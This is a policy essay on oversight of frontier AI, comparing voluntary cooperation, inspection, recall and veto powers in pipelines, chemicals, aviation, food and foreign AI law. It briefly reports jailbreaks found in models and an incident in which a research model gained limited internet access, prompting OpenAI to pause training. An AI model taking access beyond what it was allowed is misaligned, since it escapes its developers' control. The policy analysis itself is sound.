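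TSA had a serious argument for relying on cooperation. Jack Fox, who ran its pipeline programme until 2016, said that if TSA wanted something done differently, "we could have that change the next day with one phone call". Most companies seem to have been more willing to cooperate than Colonial. TSA told the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee that 80% of the operators it reviewed in fiscal year 2018 complied with the voluntary standards. When a TSA official gave 80% as the agency's target, Richard Glick, one of the two FERC commissioners, said "80% doesn't cut it", according to The Record.

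Whether 80% is enough depends on which companies are in the other 20%. One company's shutdown left much of the East Coast short of fuel, however well the others were protected. There are so few frontier developers that a single refusal could matter just as much to CAISI.

TSA also had little ability to tell whether its phone calls worked. Fox said his staff believed companies were doing the right thing but "couldn't be positive", because they lacked the expertise. The pipeline team shrank from 14 people in 2012 to Fox alone in 2014, and it still had only six in 2020, before TSA expanded it to 34. In December 2018 GAO reported that the number of reviews had varied considerably and that TSA had gone more than five years without checking whether companies fixed the problems its reviewers found.

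TSA already had the power to issue binding rules, which let it act within weeks of the attack, but it still had to learn how to write workable ones. In late May 2021 it issued its first binding rules for pipeline cybersecurity, ordering companies to report breaches, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their own practices with its guidelines. A more detailed directive followed in July. Operators complained that its technical instructions did not suit their equipment, and a year later TSA replaced it with one that set the results and let companies choose the methods.

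### Chemical plants without compulsory inspections

In chemical security, by contrast, Congress turned a compulsory programme into a voluntary one. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, plants had to report large stocks of chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. Plants the government judged high-risk also had to write a security plan and admit inspectors. The government could fine a plant that did not comply or, as a last resort, order it to stop operating. The programme covered about 3,200 plants when its legal authority lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House had voted to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

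The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, said it had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month and had found at least one security gap in more than a third of them. The figure does not measure how serious the gaps were, but it suggests that security lapses occur even under binding rules, since these plants knew that inspectors would come and could penalise them.

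After the lapse, CISA could offer plants only ChemLock, a free voluntary service that includes advice, exercises and site visits. Its inspectors knew as much as before, but they could no longer enter without an invitation or make a plant report its chemicals. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the authority.

CAISI's agreements with developers resemble ChemLock more than the programme it replaced. Operators of badly run plants may be less willing to invite CISA in than operators of plants with good security, so ChemLock visits can improve individual plants without showing CISA how safe the industry is. Similarly, CAISI can't infer much from the models it receives about the ones developers hold back.

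In electricity, pipelines and chemicals, regulators mostly had the power to inspect plants that were already running and to make their owners fix problems. These cases support giving AI testers a right of access and a way to make developers fix problems. They are weaker evidence for a veto over releases, because operators did not need new approval each time they changed their equipment.

### How early access could protect a hospital

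The government can help potential targets of an attack even when it has no authority over the developer, but the targets can decline. After Colonial Pipeline was attacked in 2021, it repeatedly rejected technical assistance from CISA, according to the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security.

Under Executive Order 14409, trusted partners can use a covered model early to look for software flaws, and the Treasury's clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, coordinates the repairs. CISA is to help small operators get security tools, which can include covered models "where appropriate".

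A hospital becomes safer only after someone with access to the model finds a flaw, someone confirms that it is real, the software's maker writes a patch, and the hospital installs it.

A large technology company that runs its own software can do all of this itself, so it gains most quickly from being a trusted partner. A rural hospital buys nearly all its software, and a powerful model might achieve little there without staff to act on the results. The hospital would probably gain more if the makers of its patient-record system had the model. The choice of partners therefore matters as much as their number, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. When the Commerce Department eased its June order against Anthropic, infrastructure operators were among the first to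 regain access to Mythos 5.

### Thirty days and the time it takes to patch

The order's 30 days are for the government. Trusted partners' head start lasts from when they get access until the public does. Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got Fable 5, while OpenAI's first partners had GPT-5.6 for only a few weeks.

Powerful models can find flaws much faster than people can fix them. In July 2026, Katie Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that only 97 (about 6%) of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported had a patch. Anthropic had not updated its public count since 22 May, so the number patched may have been higher.

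Installing patches is slow too. CyberScoop reports that Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws in a CISA catalogue, all of which hackers were already exploiting. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, and fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Since most were not fully fixed, the median presumably covers only completed repairs, so the typical wait is probably longer.

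Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, its researcher Abbasi (2026) writes that defenders are "running harder than ever, and still falling behind". Qualys sells tools for managing software flaws, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, which has since given the same staff more to patch.

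To see how these delays affect a head start, suppose the government gets a model on day 0, trusted partners get it on day 30 and the public gets it on day 60. The maker of a widely used program needs 14 days to write a patch, and customers take 43 days to install it, which is Verizon's figure.

| Event | The government finds the flaw on day 5 | A partner finds it on day 35 |
|---|---|---|
| The maker issues a patch | Day 19 | Day 49 |
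| A typical customer finishes installing it | Day 62 | Day 92 |
| The public gets the model | Day 60 | Day 60 |

If the maker runs the software on its own servers, every customer is safe as soon as the patch is ready, with at least 11 days to spare. If customers have to install the patch themselves, a partner's discovery comes about a month too late for a typical customer. The government's discovery comes only two days too late, so defenders would gain a lot if officials spent the 30 days looking for flaws as well as judging the model. But section 3 of the order does not require the NSA to pass on the flaws it finds, and the NSA also uses software flaws to spy on foreign networks.

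Small utilities and hospitals are likely to be slower than the median to install patches. A water company may be able to restart its pump controllers only during planned maintenance, and a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update to a scanner. Some industrial equipment cannot be patched at all, so the operator has to protect it another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet.

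A patch can temporarily increase the danger to customers who are slow to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maker fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. It also cites a finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches appeared on average seven days after attackers could exploit the flaw. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that the time defenders can safely wait "is shrinking" for widely used products connected to the internet, in a passage quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

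The timeline may be too pessimistic in treating the public launch as the day attackers get the model's full abilities. If the developer's safeguards hold, most attackers have to wait for an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. At the recent gap of four to seven months, that would be around day 180 at the earliest, long after a typical customer has finished. Testers who help a developer strengthen its safeguards therefore also give defenders more time.

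A power to delay could directly lengthen the head start. In the example, officials would have to delay the public launch by another 32 days to cover a typical customer after a partner discovers a flaw. The delay would achieve little if nobody used the model to find flaws in the meantime, or if customers did not install the patches.

The government could also make operators patch faster, but its existing rules were not designed for a 30-day window. NERC's cybersecurity standard for the grid has long given companies up to 35 days to assess a new patch and 35 more to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch, and it issued a directive on priorities after Executive Order 14409. Such directives generally do not apply to private companies (Wiley Rein, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026), so a private hospital, for example, can ignore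 them.

### What Gold Eagle has done so far

The administration launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the order's deadline. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Defense Department. Officials said they would use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Reports go through VINCE, an existing Carnegie Mellon University system that researchers and software makers use to coordinate repairs. Gold Eagle is supposed to remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real and decide which are most urgent. It focuses on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and many infrastructure operators use.

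On launch day, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritising flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. The administration had not named the participating companies, though Anthropic had said it would take part. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

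A shortage of money and staff may limit the clearinghouse more than a lack of legal power. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for fiscal year 2027. Moussouris warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. That delay would use up the whole head start in the timeline before anyone began writing a patch. She also pointed out that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for hackers.

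Some experts doubted that the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software firm Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well and wanted the administration to rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships. The Linux Foundation, the security company Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had recently started their own projects. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, still thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, expected small operators that cannot track new flaws themselves to benefit most, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

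Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate to share security information. A 2015 law shields them from some lawsuits over what they share, but as of early September it was due to expire at the end of the month. Wiley Rein advised participants to look for other protection, such as contract terms, in case Congress did not renew it.

In November the White House was promoting a new AI task force that did not include CISA. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that experts thought leaving CISA out could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators. Even with CISA involved, operators would not always have cooperated, as Colonial showed when it turned down the agency's help in 2021.

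### What would show that early access reduced harm

The number of flaws that partners find is a poor measure of success, because finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Moussouris wanted the government to record how many flaws organisations fix, how long they take and how often the same flaws return, before and after a programme starts. Gold Eagle began work in July, so officials would now have to reconstruct the earlier figures from older data such as Verizon's.

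The most useful figure would be the share of affected systems patched by the day the model was released, measured for each serious flaw found through early access. If that share was 70% for large banks and 10% for rural hospitals, officials would know that the head start had worked for the banks and that the hospitals needed something else.

An early warning about a flaw may prevent little harm if attackers never try to use the flaw, so patched systems alone do not prove that the warning reduced harm. Investigators could check whether attackers later used the flaw against organisations that had not installed the patch. If they did, organisations that had installed it in time probably avoided some attacks.

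The best evidence would come from fairly comparing similar organisations. More small hospitals and utilities will probably want help than the government can serve at once, so officials could choose the first group by lottery and help the rest six months later. They could compare how quickly the two groups patched their systems and how many successful attacks each suffered. Serious attacks on any one hospital are rare, so the trial would need hundreds of participants or several years to show a difference in harm, but a difference in patching times could appear within months.

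## Whether a government would use a power to block well

A power to block gives officials more control over AI models, but it improves oversight only if they block the right ones and don't block for political reasons. Critics of the American government can point to its testing centre, which is small, lost two directors between April and July 2026, has stopped publishing its research and is moving closer to the White House.

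### Staff, money and a few weeks

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, which would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff. If an expert costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

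Khan counts about five frontier developers. If each released a model every two months and the agency took a month to review each model, it would do about 30 reviews a year, with two or three under way at any time. CAISI could spend about $330,000 on each review, and AISI about $2.7 million. A staff shortage would do more damage under a veto than it does now, because an overstretched agency would either delay good models or approve models it had barely examined.

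The centre has also lacked steady leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days before officials pushed him out, Axios reported in May. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Testers can often demonstrate a danger within a few weeks, but they can't rule one out in that time. AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 within hours, but no team could show in a month that a safeguard will withstand thousands of attackers for a year. An agency that blocked only models with a demonstrated danger could therefore operate with far fewer people than one that had to certify safety. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left American think tank Third Way, proposes the harder task, a compulsory independent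 evaluation to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?"

Supporters of a veto can reply that a shortage of experts is a reason to hire more. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre, and in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Congress gave the EPA much more work in 2016 without much more money, and it could do the same to the centre.

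### Full power and little checking at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on which Amodei modelled his proposal, had full power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX. But it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing, whose employees examined parts of the design on the government's behalf. A few dozen FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

The MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It certified the plane in March 2017.

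In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and 189 people died in the crash. FAA staff then estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued instructions for pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did.

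The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. In its final report, in September 2020, it blamed excessive delegation, among other things, and described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. The FAA's power to refuse was of little use because it learned about the plane mainly from the company that wanted to sell it. An AI agency on CAISI's budget would also depend on the companies it was checking. AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards because it did not have a working copy. Anthropic has promised to lend the American testers staff and computing power.

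The second half of the MAX story gives more support to a veto. After grounding the plane, the FAA kept it out of service in the United States for 20 months, until Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. Advice alone probably would not have kept Boeing's best-selling airliner on the ground for that long.

Independent checking is expensive, though. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the certification work in house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. AI testing should need far fewer people. Khan points out that because there are so few developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

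### Testers who answer to the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal reporting to the White House. Critics quoted in the story feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

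That is a reasonable explanation, since several agencies were testing the same models. But Cairncross's office has an unusual number of roles. It receives the developers' lists of proposed trusted partners, and it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI. Cairncross was also among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. If the law let the government block releases, the same person could oversee both the people who advised on a refusal and those who decided whether to tell the public the reasons.

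None of these accounts describes the White House changing a finding, but the concern is that outsiders couldn't tell if it did. Full independence from politicians would not obviously be better, because someone voters can remove should answer for a decision that affects the whole economy. It would be enough to protect the technical finding and leave the decision to a politician. A minister who wanted to release a model against the testers' advice, or hold back one they thought harmless, would then have to do so openly.

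### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 went on sale, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction followed growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

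Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House three weeks later to let the centre publish again. In his letter, released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that other researchers build on CAISI's findings and that its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The second reason has nothing to do with restraining American companies, which suggests that the halt had drawbacks even for people who want minimal regulation.

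The pause outlasted the reason given for it. The White House said it had finished the framework by 1 August, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. Some results have come out anyway, including those from CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

The government has also kept its legal reasoning private. Bot Mutiny reports that Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework. Officials identified only one document, a draft executive order dated 24 May, and withheld it on grounds that included attorney-client privilege.

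The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping secret the tests and the flaws they find, but not the standard a developer has to meet. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a public screening measure alongside the classified benchmarks. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* notes that reviews of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits all combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. A government could therefore have a veto without as much secrecy as the US has chosen.

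### Setting the threshold and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The director is therefore also the official best placed to notice if the standard is badly drawn. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that the director must consult several other offices. Those offices are all in the executive branch, so no one outside it is in a position to catch the mistake.

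As a remedy, the federation proposes bringing in some of the research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision. Involving the centres would add time to each review, but the federation considers this manageable because the contracts already exist. The centres depend on the Defense Department for work, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

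Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make NSA review compulsory and add penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Developers could no longer decline to take part, so a mistaken threshold would do more harm than it does under a voluntary scheme, unless the law also provided for an outside check.

The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem, because the government has published no criteria for it. In its letter to Protect Democracy, the government said that the approved names came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. A water utility that buys nothing from OpenAI may therefore never be considered, however much it needs the warning. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a more alarming hypothetical, in which the Republican National Committee gets a new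 model before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present arrangement it could happen in secret.

The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One rule might admit any company whose software runs in a certain number of hospitals. An organisation that officials turned down could then at least argue that it qualified.

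### Whether coercion discouraged cooperation

Shortly after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, a cyber law expert told Bloomberg Government anonymously that the order put voluntary cooperation at risk. The expert asked why the next developer would want to work with officials who would take drastic action based on tests that a company thought inaccurate. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, predicted that companies would spend their time and money "competing for political favors".

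Events so far have gone against the expert's prediction. OpenAI still agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, though Altman began his announcement with "Bad news". Anthropic, the company with the best reason to stop cooperating, promised earlier access. The Center for American Progress attributes this cooperation to an implicit threat against every frontier developer.

Chilson's prediction looks better. In September Anthropic apparently complied when the White House asked it to keep its new models from AISI. A company that fears the government will tend to do what officials ask, even if doing so removes an independent test. The pressure seems to have increased the US government's access, while an ally temporarily lost some of its own.

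Other developers might react differently from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which can easily leave the United States or do without its government's goodwill. The best measure of a developer's frankness would be the share of serious problems it reported to the testers before the testers found them. If that share had fallen since June, the anonymous expert would have been partly right, even though the companies were handing over more models.

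The June order is also an extreme case, because Anthropic could not have known beforehand which findings would lead to a ban. If the government published its grounds for refusing a release, an engineer could discuss most flaws without worrying about the launch, though not the few that met those grounds.

### Dangers that arise without a launch

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. A power to block launches would not have helped, because the danger arose inside the company during research. On 18 August Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results).

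In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A government veto over releases would apply only at release. By then employees might have used the model for months, including to build its successor.

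Both sides can cite this episode. OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its most valuable models, which is more than any published government finding has led a developer to do. But OpenAI decided by itself when it was safe to resume.

The power to block a release does not prevent theft either. If spies copied a model's weights while officials were holding it back, the attackers would have the model and most defenders would not. The government would then do better to give defenders access quickly than to extend the delay. Protecting the weights requires security rules that apply from the day training begins.

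Foreign open-weight models are the largest gap, since American officials cannot block a release in Hangzhou or Beijing. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that American limits on releases could slow innovation at home and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind American ones, blocking an American model would keep a dangerous ability from the public for about that long. That is a strong objection to a permanent ban, because the developer would lose its product for good while the public gained only a few months. The objection is weaker against a short delay, because defenders could make good use of four months, which is nearly three times as long as organisations typically take to install a patch.

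A veto would leave out much of the risk, but it could still help with the part it covers. A licence to launch a model would not prove that anybody was watching it beforehand.

### Which objections a better law would answer

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects to any power to block. It argued in May that a regulatory choke point, even a well-intentioned one, "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. It preferred a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would need no new law, in which developers would agree to show models with important new abilities to CAISI a few weeks before release.

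The Center for American Progress is just as worried about favouritism and retaliation, but its objection is to a power without rules. It accepts that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but it would require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress override the decision.

Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would address most of the complaints about the NSA's double role and the choice of partners. They would do less to prevent political abuse, because an official can delay a model while appearing to follow the rules, and a six-month appeal would do little for a company whose model will be out of date by then. They would not fix a shortage of skilled testers. Even with fair procedures, a power to delay or block releases would not cover companies' internal use of their models, theft of models, or foreign models.

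Another difficulty with the institute's position is that officials had already created a choke point without a licensing law, through the export-control order against Anthropic. To be consistent, someone who objects to any power to block should also want Congress to limit the use of export controls against models. Without such limits, the practical choice is whether the power to block has rules.

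### A record of decisions

Opponents of any veto expect favouritism to continue after the government publishes its standards, while those who object only to a veto without rules expect favouritism to mostly disappear. A record of the government's decisions could show which group is right, provided it included approvals as well as refusals.

Officials would need to record each decision about a model on the day they made it, including the standard they applied, the evidence, their reasons and the length of the review. They would also need to note any contact with politicians or the developer's competitors. If publishing the record could help attackers exploit a flaw, officials could give the record to a court or a congressional committee first and publish it after the developer had fixed the flaw.

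An outside panel with security clearance could then read the files with the companies' names removed and say what it would have decided. Suppose it disagreed with officials about six of the 30 models in a year. If the six were spread across companies on good and bad terms with the White House, the likely problem would be uncertain science or weak staff. If officials had been harsher than the panel only towards companies in a dispute with the administration, the James Madison Institute would have a strong case, because the rules meant to prevent abuse would have failed. One year might not be enough to tell, and the panel could sometimes guess which company had made a model.

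Testing the government's competence would take longer. Officials could have a different team re-examine refused models to see whether the danger was real, and check whether approved models later caused the kind of harm that the tests were supposed to detect. After the first MAX crash, the FAA had a warning in its own estimate of 15 more. An agency would find such estimates harder to ignore if it recorded them and had to explain in writing why it was not acting on them.

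The government could begin with its decisions from 2026. It already has the evaluation that the Commerce Department says was the basis for the Fable order, and the messages approving trusted partners. It could show these to a cleared panel without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

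## Powers between inspection and a veto

A government could let developers decide on ordinary launches and still have the power to make them wait, answer questions or withdraw a model. People who favour this approach argue that there are options between voluntary testing and a licence for every release. The Congressional Research Service raised compulsory testing as an option for Congress in July 2026, but that would not necessarily give the government these powers, because a law can require a test without providing for what happens after a bad result.

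Several bills from 2026 propose powers between inspection and a veto. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would leave release decisions with developers but let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached".

A legislature could combine several of these powers:

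| Power | How it works | Who has to prove what | If nobody acts | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | No release until a set number of days after the agency gets the model | Nobody | The developer may launch when the time is up | Hand over an early version and finish it during the wait |
| Stoppable clock | The days stop counting while the agency's questions go unanswered | The developer has to supply information | The clock runs if the agency is silent and stands still if the developer is | Send long, evasive answers |
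| Written answer | The developer replies to each serious finding before launch | The developer has to give reasons | The developer may not launch | Send boilerplate |
| Publication | The agency announces serious findings | The agency has to be able to support them | The public learns nothing | Demand secrecy in return for access |
| Staged release | Only chosen users get the model for a set time | The agency has to justify the limit | Everyone gets the model on the set date | Sign up thousands of "partners" |
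| Court order | The agency asks a judge to stop the launch | The agency has to prove the danger | The developer may launch | Launch before the agency can file |
| Recall | The agency orders a released model off the market | The agency has to prove the danger | The model stays on sale | Publish the weights |

### Making a developer wait and answer

A fixed wait, like the waiting period for large mergers, would make the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 a minimum instead of a maximum. It would be hard to decide when a changed model needs a new wait. Developers adjust their filters constantly, and requiring another 30 days for every repair would punish companies for making repairs. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. It requires a new safety report after a "substantial modification", such as publishing a model's weights, but leaves the exact criteria to a regulator.

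The power to pause a review deadline helps an agency deal with a developer that gives slow or vague answers. The European Commission can suspend its merger deadlines when companies are late with information. The danger is that an agency could delay a release indefinitely by asking more questions, which is roughly how Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market. Few people regret that case, but a developer whose model will be out of date in three months would want a limit, such as one round of questions. If the testers also decide whether an answer is complete, they have something close to a veto.

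A duty to answer in writing takes up much less of a developer's time. Congress already requires the Transportation Secretary to reply within 90 days to each recommendation the NTSB sends the department, and to give reasons for refusing one. Under a similar duty, an AI developer would have to say whether it accepted a finding and what it had changed.

Even a weak answer from a company would be useful later. If criminals exploited the flaw, the victims' lawyers could show that the company had known about it and who had signed the refusal to fix it. The company would therefore expect to pay for more of the harm, which could make the repair worth its cost.

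Publication works similarly, through customers and insurers. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days and then publish, whether or not a patch is ready. An AI agency could do the same, except with flaws that nobody can fix in time. A law would have to let the agency publish without the developer's consent and stop ministers from silencing it, since the government itself halted CAISI's reports in 2026.

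### Narrower launches and court orders

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because officials asked it to. If officials had a legal power to require this, they would have to state who could use the model, for how long and why. The restriction could then expire automatically unless they renewed it. A staged release suits a dangerous model that is also useful for defence, because hospitals' software suppliers can start defensive work before the public gets access. It does little good if the first stage includes thousands of loosely vetted customers.

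A developer could also describe an early launch as a test. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Merrell used a similar gap when it sent thalidomide to over a thousand doctors, supposedly for trials. The bill's emergency power would still cover such a model, because it extends to development and internal use, but the developer might not have to publish a safety report yet.

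With a court order, a judge makes the decision instead of the developer or the White House, which answers much of the worry about favouritism. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days. If the other side has had no notice, the order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. After that, the agency has to persuade the judge at a hearing, probably against a developer with better-paid experts. Congress would have to write the standard for the judge to apply. The agency also needs to know about a launch beforehand, so a court order is much more useful when combined with a waiting period.

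### Recall, and a power the FDA has seldom used

Until the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, the FDA could ask companies to recall contaminated food but could not order them to, except for infant formula. To use the power the Act gave it, the agency must find a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or has an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious illness or death. It must then let the company recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution at once and must offer a hearing within two days. After that, only the head of the agency can order a recall.

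The FDA issued its first such order in April 2018, more than seven years after the law passed. Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company, had refused to recall products made from kratom, a plant people take for pain or as a stimulant, after the FDA found salmonella in them. The agency had begun the process twice in 2013, over pet treats and a dietary supplement, but both companies gave in before it issued an order.

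Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this pattern from a credible threat. But the law can't be the whole explanation. Most companies recalled dangerous food before 2011 too, because they feared lawsuits and because supermarkets would not stock the product. Some recalls were still slow after the FDA gained the new power. The health department's inspector general examined 30 food recalls and reported in 2017 that companies had begun them an average of 57 days after the FDA learned of the hazard.

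Recalling a hosted AI model can be much faster, as the June order against Anthropic showed, but it takes the model away from people who depend on it. An agency should therefore be able to withdraw just one feature or one group's access.

### Europe's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act is a law of this intermediate kind. It does not require approval before a company launches a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 training operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model above that level poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

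Article 92 gives the Commission the right of access that CAISI and AISI lack. Its AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or by other technical means, and it can appoint outside experts. When it demands access, it has to state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.

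Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these demands requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fine applies to refusing access. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, and it can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

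The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed amendments to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not the start of its own powers over general-purpose models. It has now had those powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

The main weakness is timing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's legal authority is clear only from launch. A developer can also launch in the United States first, which would give European officials time to see what the model does, but they could not protect European hospitals from American users or from anyone who had copied the weights.

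### China's filing and three American states

China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The filing is officially a registration, but in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it before they launch, so the regulator can keep a service off the market by not responding. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

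The company has to show that it meets the standard. Under technical guidance from 2024, it needs a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those in a test. The questions mostly concern forbidden political content, discrimination and similar topics, so a successful filing is weak evidence about whether a model can attack a power grid. The rules also exempt research and services that are not open to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a model internally or offer it abroad without filing.

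The American states have chosen disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that promised not to release a model above some level of danger could face a penalty for releasing one, though it could avoid this by writing a vaguer promise.

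New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. With no licensing office, a developer would have judged the risk itself and defended that judgement afterwards in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the ban, which was the only part of the law that addressed the release itself. The amended law closely follows California's, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

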